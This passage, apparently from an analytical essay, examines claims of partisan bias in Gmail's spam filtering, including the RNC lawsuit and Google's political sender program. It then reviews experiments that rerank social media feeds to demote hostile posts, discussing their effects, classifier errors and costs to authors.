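Republicans took the audit's figures to the Federal Election Commission, arguing that the filtering was an "in-kind contribution" to Democrats, meaning a gift of services instead of money. The complaint failed, as Krebs notes. The filtering would count as a gift only if Google meant it to favour one side, and the audit's researchers had expressly said they had no reason to think it was deliberate. Microsoft's and Yahoo's filters favoured Republicans, which also makes it less likely that Google was deliberately helping Democrats.

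The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, the RNC says the mass filtering stopped in October, after it sued.

Sending volume could explain the monthly pattern without political bias. In the audit, Gmail filtered a larger share of each party's mail in weeks when that party sent more of it, with a correlation of about 0.45 for both. If the RNC sent more mail around monthly fundraising deadlines, a filter that reacts to bursts would have caught more of it then. But if volume were the only cause, the problem should have got worse in October, just before the midterm elections. Its sudden end after a lawsuit fits better with Google having changed something, though it doesn't show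 whether Google corrected a bias, fixed a fault or made an exception.

The courts never tested these explanations. AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, reports that Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed an amended complaint in July 2024. He rejected the arguments that email services are "common carriers", like railways that must accept all passengers, and that Google had violated a California civil rights law. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026, calling the relationship between an email sender and Google "an imperfect fit" for the rules on carriers and passengers. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, adds that the RNC isn't a Gmail user and so can't claim to be a mistreated customer. A judge who dismisses a case at this stage asks whether the allegations would break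 the law if they were true, so the ruling decides whether the RNC could sue on these grounds and isn't evidence for or against bias.

After the New York Post's article, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Google's chief executive on 28 August 2025 that partisan treatment of "comparable messages or messengers" might be an unfair or deceptive practice. The word "comparable" matters because two emails with the same text can come from senders with very different mailing lists, and the spam-trap operators say that happened here. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, called the letter political posturing and argued that the First Amendment bars the government from policing a private company's editorial decisions.

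Krebs also dismisses the 2022 audit, which the letter cited, as a debunked study by political consultants. That is wrong about its authors, who worked in a university computer science department, and too harsh on the data. The audit is sound evidence that Gmail's outcomes differed in 2020, but the letter needed evidence of different rules in 2025.

WinRed describes Google's promise to stop using third-party blocklists as a victory. Inbox.GOP's March 2026 report suggests that the gap persisted after Google stopped using them, assuming that it had done so by then. The project reviewed more than 12,000 emails and says that Gmail marked over half of the Republican ones as spam. It also says that Gmail put a warning on an email from the Republican senators' campaign committee that linked to WinRed, saying that the linked site had previously hosted phishing pages. Inbox.GOP exists to show that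 Republicans are disadvantaged, so its figures need an independent check. If they hold up, third-party blocklists were at most part of the cause.

Another test, Phillips and Brandl's *US Email Politics*, found a much lower overall rate, with 13.8 percent of political emails going to spam during the 2024 campaign. Their site reviews email tools and has no obvious partisan stake. The test covered a different mix of senders and services from the 2020 audit, so the lower figure doesn't show that filtering has become less strict.

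### An exemption for political committees

In August 2026 Google quietly announced the Gmail Verified Sender Program in its online help pages, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. According to Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails*, the program lets US candidates, parties and other political committees avoid the usual spam filtering from 8 September. To qualify, they must verify their identity, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3 percent.

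The limit isn't new, since Google already tells all bulk senders to stay below 0.3 percent. But an ordinary sender with few complaints can still have mail sent to spam because of its wording, links or domain history, while a verified committee is largely protected from this. WinRed's clients should benefit if the reputation of its links was the problem. Repeating the 2020 audit with committees that joined the programme, and comparing their delivery before and after 8 September, could help settle the argument by showing how much of the gap disappears when the filter's other evidence no longer counts.

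The programme applies the same rule to both parties but can't guarantee the same outcome, because it relies on complaints. In the example of two committees with the same list, the Republican one would still break the limit and the Democratic one would not. Complaints are also easier to manipulate than a domain's history. If Google counts them separately for each mailing, 300 opponents could bring a mailing to 100,000 people to the limit by signing up for the committee's emails and reporting that one.

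A committee's past complaint rate may be a poor guide to whether it will stay under the limit. People rarely report mail that is already in the spam folder, so heavy filtering by Gmail may have kept a committee's rate low. Once its emails arrive in the inbox, more people can report them. A committee with a bought list could qualify in September and break the limit in October, a risk that one with a clean list would not face.

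The exemption means recipients get more unwanted mail. A committee that sends an appeal to a million Gmail users can stay in the programme even if almost 3,000 of them report it as spam, and many others will delete the email without reporting it. The exemption also means that Gmail treats political committees differently from all other senders. A food bank whose newsletter lands in spam because it shares a server with a spammer has no comparable programme to join, although its subscribers may want its mail just as much.

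## Experiments on live feeds

Experiments on social feeds measure what readers gain or lose when a feed shows them more or less angry content. None of them demotes rage bait directly, because a poster's intent is hard to detect. They use stand-ins such as hostility towards the other political party, or they change the ranking rule without singling out particular posts.

### What people react to and what they say they want

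Twitter's main feed ranked tweets by how likely a user was to react to them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compares this ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 American users, plus the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order.

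The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Users' rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | −0.18 |

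The ranking raised anger most among political tweets, and users preferred the chronological political tweets to the ones it picked. The researchers had predicted that the ranking would make readers less angry, reasoning that contented users come back.

The researchers then re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person wanted to see. The new top ten contained less anger and more happiness than Twitter's ranking. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might get different results.

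Other studies also find a gap between what people click on and what they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants ranked their X feeds by values they had chosen, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with X's own ranking. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts an ideal feed should put first. An older experiment, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, suggests the gap matters commercially. People were more likely to choose recommendations that matched their temptations, and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again.

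### Moving hostile posts up and down

Rating 20 tweets in a survey is very different from using a feed for a week. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds themselves in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarization is dislike of people who support the other party.

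In July and August 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that intercepted posts before they appeared on screen. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it expressed dislike of the other party or distrust of people in general. The system counted a post as hostile if at least four answers were yes. By this rule, about a tenth of the posts participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds were hostile.

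The researchers left every feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others'. Each of these two groups had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unaltered.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

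Surveys inside the feed also measured anger on a scale from 0 to 100. Demoting hostile posts lowered it by about 5 points, and showing more of them raised it by about 5. Neither effect was significant in the later survey, which used a vaguer question about how often people had felt angry on social media.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between the parties. The experiment can't show that a week of demotion would undo three years of change, because nobody measured participants' feelings again later.

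### Why a feed might learn to annoy people

X's ranking learns from replies, so it may favour posts that people object to. Epstein and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used an LLM to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared the order in which X's ranking favoured those values with each user's own order. A correlation of 1 would mean that the orders matched, and −1 that they were reversed.

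Posts from accounts that people followed matched people's own values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the ranking favoured did not (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04).

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to conflicted slightly with their values. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so if people argue with posts they object to, its ranking could show them more such posts.

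Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. They have little evidence on replies. They had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies if the paper's overall share of 6.8 percent applies. Democrats might also see more posts that clash with their values simply because X has more right-wing content, a possibility Epstein raised with 404 Media.

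X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly confirmed the explanation. He said that angry replies had been causing people to see more rage bait, and that in July 2026 X gave the reply prediction 15 times more weight for friends' posts. He said this cut rage bait about tenfold, but he didn't say how X had measured it. If he is right, a platform can reduce rage bait without classifying any post, which avoids wrongly labeling someone's post as rage bait.

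### Larger and longer tests

Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago built feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create them. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement and the second by time. The third demoted very prolific posters and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

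The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The third feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. One ranking, shown to 1,400 people, demoted insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage, and promoted compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly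 people felt towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Well-being, knowledge of the news and empathy for the other side did not measurably change.

Only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own. Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that demoting outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations and adding news from credible sources reduced it by 0.044. The second ranking did not demote posts for being angry, so a platform may be able to get the same benefit without classifying posts as toxic.

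In the largest experiment, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), an Indian video platform gave 2 million users randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged. The study counted a post as toxic if it was political and Perspective scored it as abusive. Users with random feeds saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts in a month, but shared only 20 percent fewer, because they were more likely to share the ones they saw.

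Despite that average, users who had previously seen very little toxic content saw more of it than similar users whose feeds had not changed, about 13 toxic posts in the month compared with 10.

### How wrong demotions disappear in the average

These experiments assign feeds at random, so a difference between groups can be attributed to the changed feed, including the classifier's mistakes. Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect of demoting posts that GPT-3.5 flags, which isn't quite the same as demoting hostile posts.

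Missed posts stay in the feed and weaken the measured effect. Slow replies caused more misses, because the system recorded a "no" whenever GPT-3.5 took more than eight seconds to answer a question.

False positives barely affect readers, because another post takes the place of the wrongly demoted one. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The loss falls on the person who wrote the demoted post, who wasn't a participant and wasn't surveyed.

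Suppose a classifier demotes ten posts in a reader's feed, eight hostile and two legitimate, and each hostile post would have cooled the reader's feelings towards the other party by 0.25 degrees. The measured benefit is 2 degrees. If the platform lowers the threshold and the classifier flags ten more posts, two hostile and eight legitimate, the benefit rises to 2.5 degrees. An experimenter who measures only readers' feelings would prefer the lower threshold, even though half of the demoted posts are now legitimate.

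These experiments would count some of the classifier's mistakes as benefits. An accurate report that a party's officials tampered with ballots makes readers angry and less warm towards that party. If the classifier wrongly flags the report as hostile, readers will be calmer and warmer towards the party, and the experiment will record an improvement.

The extension could have wrongly demoted many posts. It demoted an average of 85 posts per person per day, or over 200,000 in a week across the roughly 360 people in that group. At 90 percent precision, roughly what Meta reports for its removals, over 20,000 of those demotions would be wrong. Piccardi and colleagues report 92 percent precision for the filter that finds political posts. For the eight questions, they cite earlier work in which the model's answers correlated highly with people's, but that correlation doesn't measure how many flagged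 posts were legitimate.

These demotions were also severe. The extension multiplied a post's position in the feed by its score out of eight, then by ten, and moved the post down that many places. A post in third place with a score of four dropped 120 places, more than the 94 posts the typical participant saw in a day. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything" because of possible censorship concerns, but participants still saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than their control group. If X did this to everyone, a wrongly flagged post that would have reached 3,000 people might reach about 270. That harms the author nearly as much as removal, so by the threshold rule the platform should be nearly as certain before demoting a post as before removing it.

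GPT-3.5 flagged 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 percent of those in Democrats' feeds. Readers in both parties benefited about equally, but accounts popular with Republicans might lose more reach. The difference in flagging rates could come from more hostile posts in Republicans' feeds, more classifier errors on those feeds, or both. To find out, people would have to label a sample of flagged posts from each party's feeds.

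### Time spent and engagement

A platform that sells advertising has a reason to reject any change that makes people leave. The experiments give widely different estimates of how much less people would use the platform.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts demoted for a week | 42.2 minutes a day on X instead of 46.8, not statistically significant |
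| Northwestern University | Engagement feed compared with the other two for eight weeks | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings over six months | Per day, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook, 0.2 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X |
| Kalra | Random posts, measured over a month | 35 percent less time |

The figures for Piccardi and colleagues come from the 2024 version of their paper. In the published version, people with less hostile feeds did spend less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder. However, participants liked a smaller share of the hostile posts they saw (4.6 percent) than of other political posts (5.2 percent), so a platform might lose few likes by replacing hostile posts with calmer political ones.

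For someone who used all three platforms, the changes Stray and colleagues found would add up to about 15 seconds less use a day. Stafford speculates that X had become so provocative that a calmer feed felt like a respite, but Stray says the team doesn't know why X differed. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, whereas users of the third Bluesky feed enjoyed the platform more than users of the engagement feed did.

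Kalra's 35 percent is a poor estimate of how much a platform would lose by demoting bait, because replacing the feed with random posts also removes the cooking videos and film songs that someone came for. It shows why platforms won't give up personalisation voluntarily. The users who had seen the most toxic content cut their viewing most and reported spending more time on other platforms, so the problem may simply have moved there.

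The time people spend on a platform this week may also be a poor guide to whether they stay for years. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* cites a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that ranking partly by users' survey answers can improve retention.

### How far the results carry over

All the effects on feelings towards the other party are small, and the effects on anger may end with the session. Supporters of these changes reply that a platform could keep them running indefinitely. Stray and colleagues still found lower polarization after several months. They expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because creators would get less attention from divisive posts. But creators could also learn to write provocative posts that the classifier misses. An experiment on a few thousand feeds wouldn't show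 this, because creators would have no reason to adapt to it.

Changing the ranking may also fail to reverse its earlier effects on some users. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 Americans. Switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm moved their opinions in a conservative direction, but switching others from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. This may be because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm.

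Volunteers who install a browser extension may not behave like other users. Piccardi and colleagues also paid participants, sent them daily reminders and excluded those whose feeds had almost no politics. The data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* include code that appears to reweight participants to match a Pew survey. Reweighting can correct for differences such as age, but not for willingness to let researchers rearrange a feed. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 participants but only 3,739 responses to the final survey, though people dropped out at similar rates in every group.

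Kalra's experiment largely avoids this problem because users didn't volunteer, and the platform relied on its terms of service for consent. A survey of over 8,000 of them found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. This is evidence against a large effect on attitudes from random feeds in India, but the experiment didn't test whether demoting hostile posts makes Americans feel warmer towards the other party.

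The experimenter also decides what counts as hostile. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight factors from earlier research on threats to democracy that both parties can pose, and published the prompts so that anyone can dispute them. Some of the prompts are very broad. Under the one for biased evaluation of facts, such messages may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most opinion columns. Letting each user decide would avoid imposing one definition, but the Twitter users kept hostility towards the other side when they chose for themselves. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on personal values could become echo chambers.

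Justified anger is the hardest case for any of these definitions. Suppose a woman writes, "They closed our only polling station and called it a saving. I'm done talking to anyone who voted for them, and I don't trust a soul on that council." GPT-3.5 could plausibly classify this post as showing dislike of the other party, refusal of contact with its supporters, general distrust and a one-sided account of the facts, which is enough for demotion. If the polling station did close, demoting the post would mean fewer people learned about it.

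Stray and colleagues' ranking could treat her post similarly, because it counts moral outrage against a post regardless of the cause. They acknowledge that conflict is a basic feature of democracy and not necessarily harmful. To measure how much reach legitimate posts lose, a platform could demote a random half of the posts its classifier flags, have people check which flagged posts were legitimate, and compare the legitimate posts' views between the two halves. A browser extension that changes a few thousand feeds can't measure this, because it barely affects how many people see any one post.
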